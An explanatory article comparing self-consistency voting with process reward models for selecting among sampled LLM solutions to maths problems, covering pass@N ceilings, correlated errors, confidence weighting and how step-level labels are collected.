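# Choosing among sampled solutions with process reward models or self-consistency, and the case for step-level rewards in oversight

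## Sampling many solutions and selecting one

A large language model that attempts the same mathematics problem twenty times will often give several different answers. Repeated sampling uses this variation by having the model write many solutions and a separate procedure, the selector, pick one to return. Self-consistency, also known as majority voting, is a selector that returns the most common final answer. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that scores each step of a solution for correctness, and a selector based on a PRM picks a solution whose steps score well.

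The choice between them matters for accuracy and for how people supervise AI systems. A vote over final answers doesn't require anyone to read the reasoning, whereas step scores apply to particular lines of it. Some researchers argue that step scores make a model's reasoning easier to inspect and correct, and that training on them gives the model safer incentives than training on final answers.

### Written reasoning and repeated samples

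A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models produce one when the prompt includes a few worked examples. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, but when they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, including the working more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models.

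Writing steps did not help every model. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had found in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that their models did worse on competition problems when the models wrote a solution before answering than when they answered at once. Wei and colleagues saw gains only at around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model); smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. On easier problems, a small model could still benefit if its training included worked solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems when trained to write out the steps and 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone.

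The steps also seem to do more than give the model extra computing time. Wei and colleagues prompted models to write a row of dots before the answer, and separately to write the reasoning after the answer. Both variants performed about as well as no reasoning.

Repeated samples differ because of how a model generates text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so repeating it gives (in principle) the same text each time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model's raw score for token i is z_i, the probability of drawing it is

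p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an unlikely token sampled early in a solution can lead the model to use a different equation or make an error it never corrects.

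Sampling temperatures are typically moderate. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. Cobbe and colleagues used 0 for a single guess and 0.7 for 100 guesses. They also found that continuing to train a model on the same problems kept raising its single-guess accuracy but sharply reduced the share of problems it could solve in 100 guesses. The model had become overconfident, and its guesses covered fewer possibilities.

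### What a selector can win

The generator is the model that writes the solutions, and a candidate is one sampled solution, consisting of its steps and final answer. Pass@N, also called test@N, coverage or oracle accuracy, is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct. No selector can have higher accuracy than pass@N, because it can only choose among the candidates.

A small invented case shows the room this leaves. A generator writes five candidates for each of four problems.

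| Problem | Correct candidates | Chance that a random candidate is correct | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | yes |
| B | 3 of 5 | 60% | yes |
| C | 1 of 5 | 20% | yes |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0% | no |

Single-sample accuracy is the average of the third column, 45%. Pass@5 is 75%, because the generator solved three of the four problems at least once. A selector can therefore gain at most 30 points over picking at random. Selection makes no difference on problem A, where every candidate is correct, or on problem D, where none is. A vote gets B right. On C, a vote fails if any two of the four wrong candidates share an answer, whereas a scorer succeeds if it rates the one correct candidate above the other four. A scorer that favors persuasive errors could do worse than the 45% expected from picking at random.

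Researchers usually draw a large pool of N samples and estimate pass@k for smaller k from it. If c of the N samples for a problem are correct, the chance that k of them, drawn without replacement, include at least one correct one is

1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k),

and pass@k is the average of this over all problems. For the table above, k = 2 gives 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0, so pass@2 is 57.5%.

In practice the gap can be large. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition problems. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised pass@N from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the best result from the three selectors they tried (a vote, the top choice of a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores) rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting misses a correct answer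 that appears once in a thousand samples, because that answer never becomes the most common one. The reward model scored whole solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how a step-level scorer would have done. Where a program can check the work, as with unit tests for code or a proof checker for formal mathematics, most of the gain in pass@N turns into solved problems.

Pass@N can be misleading at very large N because it counts a candidate as correct if its final answer matches, regardless of the reasoning. On a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have about a 63% chance of including the right answer. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solves 0.27% of competition problems in one try and 57% in 10,000 tries, and some of that gain may come from lucky guesses. A selector that judges reasoning would be right to reject such guesses,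 so the highest accuracy it could usefully reach is probably somewhat below pass@N.

### Agreement and learned scorers

Methods for selecting a solution when a problem has no automatic check fall into two families. One relies on agreement between answers. Correct solutions reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect solutions tend to reach different answers because they can go wrong in many ways. Self-consistency returns the most frequent final answer. It needs no training or second model, but a program must be able to compare the answers.

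The other family uses a learned scorer. Wang and colleagues looked at the alternative of returning the candidate to which the generator assigned the highest probability, using PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. After adjusting for length, PaLM assigned similar probabilities to different solutions to the same problem, so the probabilities were little help in identifying the correct one. They offered this as an explanation for why earlier teams had trained separate scorers.

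Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained the best known of those early scorers, which they called a verifier. A model like this, trained to predict whether a whole solution is correct, is now usually called an outcome reward model (ORM).

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the GSM8K training problems for two epochs (two passes through the data). This is the generator. Two epochs teach it the basic skills, and beyond that its solutions begin to lose variety.
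2. Sample 100 solutions from the generator for each training problem, and mark each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
3. Train a second model for one epoch to predict those marks, given the problem and the solution.

With about 7,500 training problems, this yields some 750,000 marked solutions without anyone having to read them. At test time, the generator writes 100 candidate solutions to a new problem and the system returns the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a scorer of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. According to figures Wang and colleagues quote from the same work, adding a scorer to the 175-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy from 35% to 55%.

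In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments with 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then declined. They suggested that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. Choosing the answer by a vote among the top few candidates worked better than taking the single highest-scoring one, and with 100 candidates, a vote among the top three to five worked best. A small scorer paired with a large generator did much better than the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the scorer often relied on coarse cues and did not check the solution thoroughly.

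The training data also labels some solutions correct when they reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. And because each label covers a whole solution, it doesn't show where an incorrect one went wrong.

Cobbe and colleagues' scorer produced a number after every token, but every token in a solution had the same training target, which was whether the final answer was correct. A PRM instead learns from labels on the individual steps. Even so, the token scores gave an early indication of what a supervisor might do with a finer signal. In one hand-picked example, the score falls over the course of a solution, and the scorer classifies the solution as incorrect after the text gives a total of $64 when the sum should have been $88, so a person looking for the mistake would have known roughly where to look.

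### The benchmarks and their present state

Most comparisons between selectors use a handful of public problem sets with answers that a program can grade.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty.
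- MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training data and kept these for evaluation.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest of 15 questions in three hours for strong high-school students. The MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, requires every answer to be a whole number from 000 to 999. The two papers set each year make 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.
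- OlympiadBench, which He, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *OlympiadBench*, assembled, has 8,476 olympiad-level and Chinese college-entrance problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese. Selector comparisons may use only part of it.

MATH and OlympiadBench were hard when they appeared. The first models tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave several university students 20 MATH problems each. One who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best model in He and colleagues' first tests on OlympiadBench scored 17.97%.

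Leading models have since come close to the maximum score on the older benchmarks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models. In early 2024, He and colleagues cited a score of 97.0% on GSM8K for GPT-4 with special prompting. OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% on MATH later that year, according to Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. The leaderboard in Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) ends in January 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4%, and the company no longer runs new models on it. Scores on AIME neared the maximum soon after those on MATH. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, note that xAI's Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems as soon as they came out, and *Riemann-Bench* (2026)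 describes frontier models' AIME scores as near-perfect.

The early scores, such as the rise from 57% to 74% on GSM8K that a selector gave a 2022 model, therefore don't show whether a machine can do grade-school arithmetic today. The difference between two selectors choosing from the same candidates can still be informative, provided there is room for a better selector to raise the score. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured that room for one open model, Qwen3-235B, with 12 candidates per problem. Voting came within 1.2 points of the ceiling, the score a perfect selector would get, on GSM8K and within 3.4 points on MATH-500. It fell 13.7 points short on OlympiadBench and 20 points short on AIME 2024, though AIME has only 30 problems, so 20 points is six answers. The same benchmark can leave almost no room for improvement with one generator and a lot with another. The ranking of selectors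 may also change as generators improve, so results from 2022 and 2026 need to be read with their generators in mind.

One question in this research is which selector returns the correct answer more often from the same candidates. Another is whether an overseer, the person or system responsible for checking a model's work, would still have reason to score the steps if voting picked answers just as well. Lightman and colleagues argued that feedback on steps has advantages besides accuracy: it gives the exact location of an error, is easier for people to interpret, and directly rewards a model for following reasoning that humans endorse.

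## Self-consistency: voting on the final answer

Self-consistency begins with a short program that extracts the final answer, a_i, from each candidate i; Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". The method then ignores the chains of thought and returns the answer with the highest count,

argmax_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a),

where 1(a_i = a) is 1 if candidate i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. The name "majority voting" is slightly misleading, because the winner only needs more votes than any other answer. Twelve votes out of 40 can be enough.

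Wang and colleagues describe this as marginalising over reasoning paths. To marginalise over a variable is to add up the probabilities of all its possible values, so that it drops out. Here the variable is the chain of thought, r. The probability that the generator answers a to question q is

P(a | q) = Σ_r P(r, a | q),

which adds up every chain of thought that could end in a. There are far too many chains to list, but the share of samples that end in a is an estimate of the sum.

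One of their examples asks how far apart the two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip, with the first stop after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. PaLM's greedy solution subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and computed 45 − 20 = 25. Suppose, with invented figures, that the solution ending in 40 has a probability of 10% and that four different solutions ending in 25 have 6% each. Then 25 is the more likely answer, with a total probability of 24%, even though the most likely single solution ends in 40.

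### The 2022 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested four models without extra training: UL2, LaMDA and PaLM from Google, and two versions of GPT-3 from OpenAI. Every arithmetic prompt contained the same eight worked examples. They sampled 40 solutions per problem, took the most common final answer, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs. The baseline was a single greedy solution. The results on GSM8K were as follows.

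| Model | Greedy solution | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |

The two strongest models gained 17.9 points each, and the weakest gained 3.2. Most of the improvement usually came from the first five or ten samples. The variety that sampling produces seems to matter, not just the number of votes. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 times and voted among the 40 greedy answers, accuracy was 19.2%, compared with 27.7% from sampling. They also found that the winning answer's share of the votes correlated strongly with accuracy, so a narrow win can indicate a doubtful answer.

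They then tested whether some votes should count for more than others. In one variant, each solution's vote was proportional to the probability PaLM had assigned to it, adjusted for length:

exp((1/K) Σ_k log P(t_k)),

where K is the number of tokens and P(t_k) is the probability of the k-th token given everything before it. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for equal votes. With adjusted probabilities as similar as PaLM's, the weighted vote was nearly an ordinary one. In another variant they divided each answer's total weight by its number of votes, which left only the average probability to decide. Accuracy fell to 22.1%, far below a single greedy solution, since an answer that appeared once could now beat one that appeared thirty times. Nearly all the useful information was in the count.

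Later models' probabilities separate correct solutions from wrong ones somewhat better. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested the same length-adjusted probability on nine newer models. When they paired a correct and an incorrect solution to the same question, the correct one had the higher probability in 59.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the model whether its solution was correct, and using the probability it gave to "yes", raised the figure to 62.3%. This is a weak signal for any one pair, but it can still help when a vote is close.

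### Why voting has a ceiling

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the generator gives that answer. The vote therefore settles on the generator's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct, a limit that Bay and Yearick (2026) call the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

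Two invented problems show how much the vote's accuracy depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. On both, the generator gives the correct answer 30% of the time. On the first problem, 14 wrong answers have a 5% chance each. On the second, one wrong answer has a 35% chance and seven others have a 5% chance each. The table gives the chance that the vote returns the correct answer, with ties broken at random.

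| Samples | Wrong answers scattered at 5% each | One wrong answer at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 68% | 40% |
| 40 | 98% | 35% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 27% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2% |

When errors are scattered, voting over 40 samples makes a generator that is wrong 70% of the time almost perfectly reliable. When one wrong answer is popular, voting helps a little at first by eliminating the rare wrong answers, then hurts accuracy as the popular answer, at 35%, pulls ahead. Single-sample accuracy is the same on both problems, and so is pass@10, at 97%, so neither metric distinguishes them. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) makes the general point that correctness labels alone do not usually determine how accurate a vote will be; one also needs to know which answers match.

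The speed at which the vote settles depends on the margin, γ, between the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with N independent samples and A possible answers, the chance of the vote returning anything other than the most common answer is at most

(A − 1) · exp(−Nγ² / 2).

The margin is 25 points on the first invented problem and 5 points on the second. The formula squares the margin, so one that is a fifth as large needs about 25 times as many samples for the same exponential factor. A vote can therefore look undecided over many samples on a problem where it will eventually be wrong.

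Bay and Yearick measured the ceiling using published sets of samples. In one set, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, attempted each MATH-500 problem 256 times. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of problems, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of problems. On more than half of the problems that voting solved, the correct answer therefore won with a minority of the votes, as in the scattered problem above. They also reanalysed Brown and colleagues' 10,000-sample runs on GSM8K. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pass@N rounded to 100%, while voting stopped at 87%.

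### Correlated errors

Voting removes mistakes that vary between candidates, but not a mistake that most of them share. Samples from one model often share mistakes because they have the same training and prompt in common. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied the extreme case, where a model gives the same incorrect response in every sample. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but these repeated errors stayed as common or became more common. Starting again doesn't help much either. In tests on planning workflows, a task outside mathematics, *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) found that when a vote with Qwen3.5-9B had chosen a wrong plan, a second independent run chose the same wrong plan in 24 of 25 cases.

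Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the tendency as the probability that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same problem are identical. For the invented problems above, this would be 7% with scattered errors and 29% with the popular wrong answer. Althoubi used Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a long chain of thought, to compare the same parameters in both modes. With eight samples per problem on MATH-500, switching reasoning on raised the probability from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter version. It rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. Because a model makes fewer errors when it reasons, and the remaining ones may come from harder problems, Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The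 probability rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

When modern reasoning models make errors, their samples more often give the same wrong answer, but this did not make voting clearly worse overall. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average, and those are the problems where the pattern of errors can decide the vote. On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%, with or without reasoning.

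Researchers sometimes express the damage as a number of effective votes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of N voters, the formula is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

so eight samples with ρ = 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones. The formula is a poor guide to voting among samples from one model. For a fixed problem, the samples are separate random draws, and Bay and Yearick found that a model's success rate on a problem barely changed between five runs, which put the correlation at 0.0007. The vote fails on some problems because all the draws come from a distribution in which a wrong answer is the most common.

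Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, also reported correlations at or below zero and took them as evidence that wrong answers were already scattered. The estimates can't support that conclusion, because the method treats the share of correct votes on a problem as the model's true success rate. With N samples, the correlation then equals −1/(N − 1) whatever the votes were. Nitarach's listed values match this formula: −0.5 for three samples and −0.143 for eight.

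Nitarach's results from the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, which set 50 olympiad-level problems with a five-hour limit, are more informative. Voting among eight samples from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, with somewhat more weight on confident ones, solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, and 42 in the best run. The organisers estimated that 20 samples would include a correct answer on about 45.5 problems. Nitarach attributes the gap to correct answers being outvoted, although some of it must come from comparing eight samples with 20. Giving samples different instructions, such as "work backwards", to make their errors more varied scored between 38 and 40, which is within the normal variation between runs. Using different models as voters may help more, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also share errors, especially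 accurate models and those from the same developer.

A higher average can also hide losses on many individual problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. Multiple choice makes this more likely, because wrong answers are split among only three options. Many of the losses matter little in practice, since a model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time would probably have got it wrong anyway. But they mean that a large vote share is weakest as evidence on the hardest questions, where a supervisor would most want to rely on it.

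### Weighting votes by confidence

Voting uses many tokens. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Think with Confidence* that raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% with voting took 511 additional solutions per question and 100 million additional tokens. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use the generator's confidence to try to reach the same accuracy with fewer tokens.

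Confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), from Taubenfeld and colleagues, has the model rate its confidence in each solution after writing it and gives more weight to solutions with higher ratings. If c_i is the confidence in solution i, its vote is proportional to exp(c_i / T), where T is a tunable setting. A very large T gives an ordinary vote, and with T near zero the highest-rated solution determines the answer. On average over nine models and four benchmarks, plain voting needed 18.6 samples to match the accuracy of CISC with ten, so CISC used 46% fewer. With the same number of samples, CISC improved accuracy by only about 1% in relative terms. *VecCISC* (Petullo, George and colleagues, 2026) groups similar solutions so that fewer need a rating, which cut token use by a further 47% without losing accuracy.

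*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) proposed self-certainty, a confidence measure that needs no separate rating. It measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform, so it is higher when they are concentrated on a few tokens. Kang and colleagues rank the solutions by self-certainty and give the higher-ranked ones more votes. With 64 samples on MATH, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.4% with plain voting to 64.1%, while returning the single most confident solution scored only 56.7%. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) also found that self-certainty worked better for weighting votes than for picking one solution, with accuracies of 79.6% and 73.9% respectively from 256 samples.

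DeepConf, a method from Fu and colleagues, can also stop a solution partway. It averages the model's confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and abandons a solution when the average drops below a threshold. In its more aggressive setting, DeepConf used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a 512-sample vote, usually with similar or better accuracy. When DeepConf instead kept the most confident tenth of finished solutions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 97.0% to 99.9%. The same filter lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9% on problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Fu and colleagues attribute such drops to the model being confident in wrong solutions.

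Two later studies cast doubt on how much these scores add. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, applied DeepConf's score to 8,000 solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The score mostly tracked length. Longer solutions had lower minimum confidence and were also more often wrong. After Mallappa adjusted for length, the score was no better than chance at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and stopping solutions early was no better than sampling fewer of them. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, a total of 280 combinations, and found no statistically significant improvement over plain voting. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

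These studies used 16 and 8 samples per problem, and Althoubi did not test filtering, so they don't rule out DeepConf's gains with larger models and hundreds of samples. But they do make it harder to attribute those gains to better judgment of the reasoning. The savings CISC reports at small budgets are plausible and useful, but a confidence score from the generator helps little when the generator is confidently wrong. The weights can also come from a separate PRM, as in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

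### Where voting does not apply

Voting requires answers that a program can match. For numbers this is mostly a matter of formatting, such as treating 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. But two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common, and so may two essays or computer programs. If every candidate is different, each gets one vote and the method amounts to picking at random. Wang and colleagues suggested that voting could extend to free text, given a good test of whether two texts agree. In one attempt, universal self-consistency, a language model reads the candidates and chooses the most consistent one. When Kang and colleagues tried this on code generation, it did worse than a single greedy solution with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but better with a larger model.

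Even when answers are easy to compare, voting doesn't evaluate the individual steps. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the question is whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. One sampled solution correctly answers no, giving populations of about 88,000 for the Georgia city and about 95,000 for Albany, New York. Neither figure is quite right, but the solution still counts as a full vote for the correct answer. A solution whose only error is an arithmetic slip in its last line adds nothing to the correct answer's count. To know which lines to trust, a person would have to read the solutions or find some other way to check them.

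## Process reward models: what a step score means and where labels come from

A process reward model is an attempt to automate that check. Given the problem and a solution up to the end of some step, it outputs a number between 0 and 1 for that step. Lightman and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning a language model to predict a label after the last token of each step, so a single pass over a finished solution scores every step. Their generator writes each step on a new line, so line breaks separate the steps.

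Training compares the scores with existing labels. If step i has the label y_i, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and the PRM gives it the score r_i, the loss on a solution is

−Σ_i [y_i log r_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − r_i)],

summed over the steps. Scoring a good step 0.9 costs 0.11, and scoring it 0.1 costs 2.30. Over a large dataset, the loss is lowest when r_i equals the share of such steps that have the label 1. The score therefore means whatever the labels meant, and researchers have used "good" in at least three senses.

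### Validity, correctness so far, and value

A step can be good in the sense of being valid: it follows from the problem and the steps before it, even if one of those is wrong. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, give a strict version for symbolic logic, in which a step is valid if its conclusion is derivable from the initial facts and the previous steps. A more demanding sense is correctness so far, which requires the step and everything before it to be right. And a step can be good because a correct final answer is still likely from there. This is a value estimate, and Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, define the step score that way:

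q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | c_t, π),

where c_t is the problem plus the first t steps and π is the model that finishes the solution.

An invented solution shows how much the three can differ. The problem is to find how far a car goes if it travels for 2 hours at 60 km/h and then for 3 hours at 40 km/h. The last column gives hypothetical results from a model finishing the solution eight times from each step.

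| Step | Valid? | All correct so far? | Completions that reach 240 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The first part covers 2 × 60 = 120 km. | yes | yes | 8 of 8 |
| 2. The average speed is (60 + 40) / 2 = 50 km/h. | no | no | 5 of 8 |
| 3. The second part covers 3 × 40 = 120 km. | yes | no | 7 of 8 |
| 4. The total is 120 + 120 = 240 km. | yes | no | 8 of 8 |

Step 2 is wrong because the car spends longer at the lower speed and averages 48 km/h. In three of the completions, the model multiplies 50 by 5 hours and gets 250. In the other five, it adds up the two parts without using the average. Step 2 is a trace error, a wrong step in a solution whose final answer is correct. A PRM trained on validity should give one low score here, and a PRM trained on correctness so far should give three low scores. A value model should give no very low scores.

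A correct step can also have a low value. One problem in Lightman and colleagues' appendix is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which their generator solved in 0.1% of attempts. The solution their PRM ranked highest begins with the remark that 100° is not a special angle and that some identities will be needed. The remark is true, but its estimated value would presumably be close to 0.1%, since almost every continuation fails.

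Some definitions are mixed. *PRISM* (2026) describes a verifier that marks a step −1 if it is wrong or depends on an earlier wrong step. Under that rule, step 3 above passes because it doesn't use the average speed. If the solution had continued with 5 × 50 = 250, that line would fail, even though the multiplication is right.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a model should be called a PRM only if it judges whether the current step is correct, and that a model that predicts future success is a value model. Many published PRMs are value models by this standard because of where their labels came from.

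### Human labels

The best-known human labels are PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected on GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Under the labelling instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. The paper's main text describes neutral slightly differently, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as one that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. The difference matters little because the final PRM treats neutral steps as positive. A high score from it therefore means roughly that a step isn't wrong, though the step may be useless.

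The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution, so that they would not favour one route to it. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening problems. This fairly low bar suggests that even careful readers often disagree about which step is wrong.

Collection began with a trial phase, about 5% of the data, in which labellers judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress. In the main phase, labellers read whole solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

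Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake for two reasons. It keeps the comparison with outcome supervision simple, since both kinds of feedback give the same information on a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake on an incorrect one. It also keeps the labelling effort similar, because a person without an answer key has to find a mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong. But stopping there also affects what the score means. Every labelled step follows a stretch with no known errors, so validity and correctness so far always coincide in the data. The labels therefore don't determine how the PRM should score a sound step after a mistake, such as step 3 in the car example.

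They also selected which solutions to label. Labelling obvious errors does little to improve a PRM that already detects them, so they looked for convincing wrong solutions, meaning those that ended in a wrong answer but got a high score from the best PRM they had so far. Unless the automatic grading is mistaken, the PRM must have scored at least one step too high in each of these. They did this in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. The share of labelled solutions with a correct ending fell from 85.1% in the trial phase to 13.2% in the main phase. Still, 74.1% of the labelled steps in the main phase were correct, since a solution that goes wrong usually starts with correct steps.

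The full collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing the quality-control items and the tasks that labellers couldn't complete leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. In a smaller experiment, with the large PRM standing in for human labellers, Lightman and colleagues estimated that each label on solutions chosen for being convincing but wrong was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen ones. They couldn't confirm that retraining between rounds helps. When they tried it in the smaller experiment, it was unstable for reasons they didn't find.

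### Monte Carlo labels

Few research groups can pay for a million human judgments. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with more sampling, and defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label step i, a model called the completer finishes the solution N times from the end of that step. A program then compares the final answers, a_1 to a_N, with the known correct answer, a*. The hard label is

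y_i = 1 if a_j = a* for at least one j, and 0 otherwise,

and the soft label is the share of completions that succeed,

y_i = (1/N) Σ_j 1(a_j = a*).

Peiyi Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step. In the car example, five of the eight completions from the wrong step 2 reached the correct answer, so the step's soft label is 5/8, or 0.625. Its hard label is 1 because at least one completion succeeded. All four steps get a hard label of 1, so a PRM trained on these labels would learn to rate every step as correct.

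The hard label is a test of whether success from a step is possible. If the completer succeeds from a certain step 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight completions is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. At a success rate of 30%, the chance is 94%. Peiyi Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand and found that hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time with four completions, and less often with more, possibly because more completions make the test easier to pass. Soft labels kept moving closer to the human labels as completions increased. PRMs trained on either kind performed about equally well, so the team used hard labels, which are simpler to train on.

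On difficult problems, the opposite error occurs. For the trigonometry problem above, with the same generator as completer, the chance that at least one of eight completions from the harmless first remark would succeed is less than 1%. The hard label would almost certainly be 0, and the PRM would be trained to treat a true statement as a bad step.

The quality of the labels also depends on the completer. Peiyi Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced better labels, and that a completer did better on questions it had seen in training. They labelled about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH without anyone reading them. The drawback is computing time, since a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the labels still depend on the final answer. They require a problem with a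 known answer, and they can't distinguish a sound step from an unsound one if both lead to that answer equally often.

A value estimate is also always relative to some model. Suppose a strong completer made the labels and a weaker generator writes the candidates. The PRM then predicts how often the strong model would succeed, which is too optimistic for the weak one. Qiao and colleagues split the error of a score r into two parts,

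r − q_weak = (r − q_strong) + (q_strong − q_weak),

where q_strong and q_weak are the two models' true chances of success from that step. More training data can shrink the first difference but has no effect on the second. They tested this on problems with images, training a PRM on existing Monte Carlo labels and comparing its scores with the success rate of a 2-billion-parameter model over 16 completions per step. The scores were too high on average, and more so on a type of problem that was absent from the training data.

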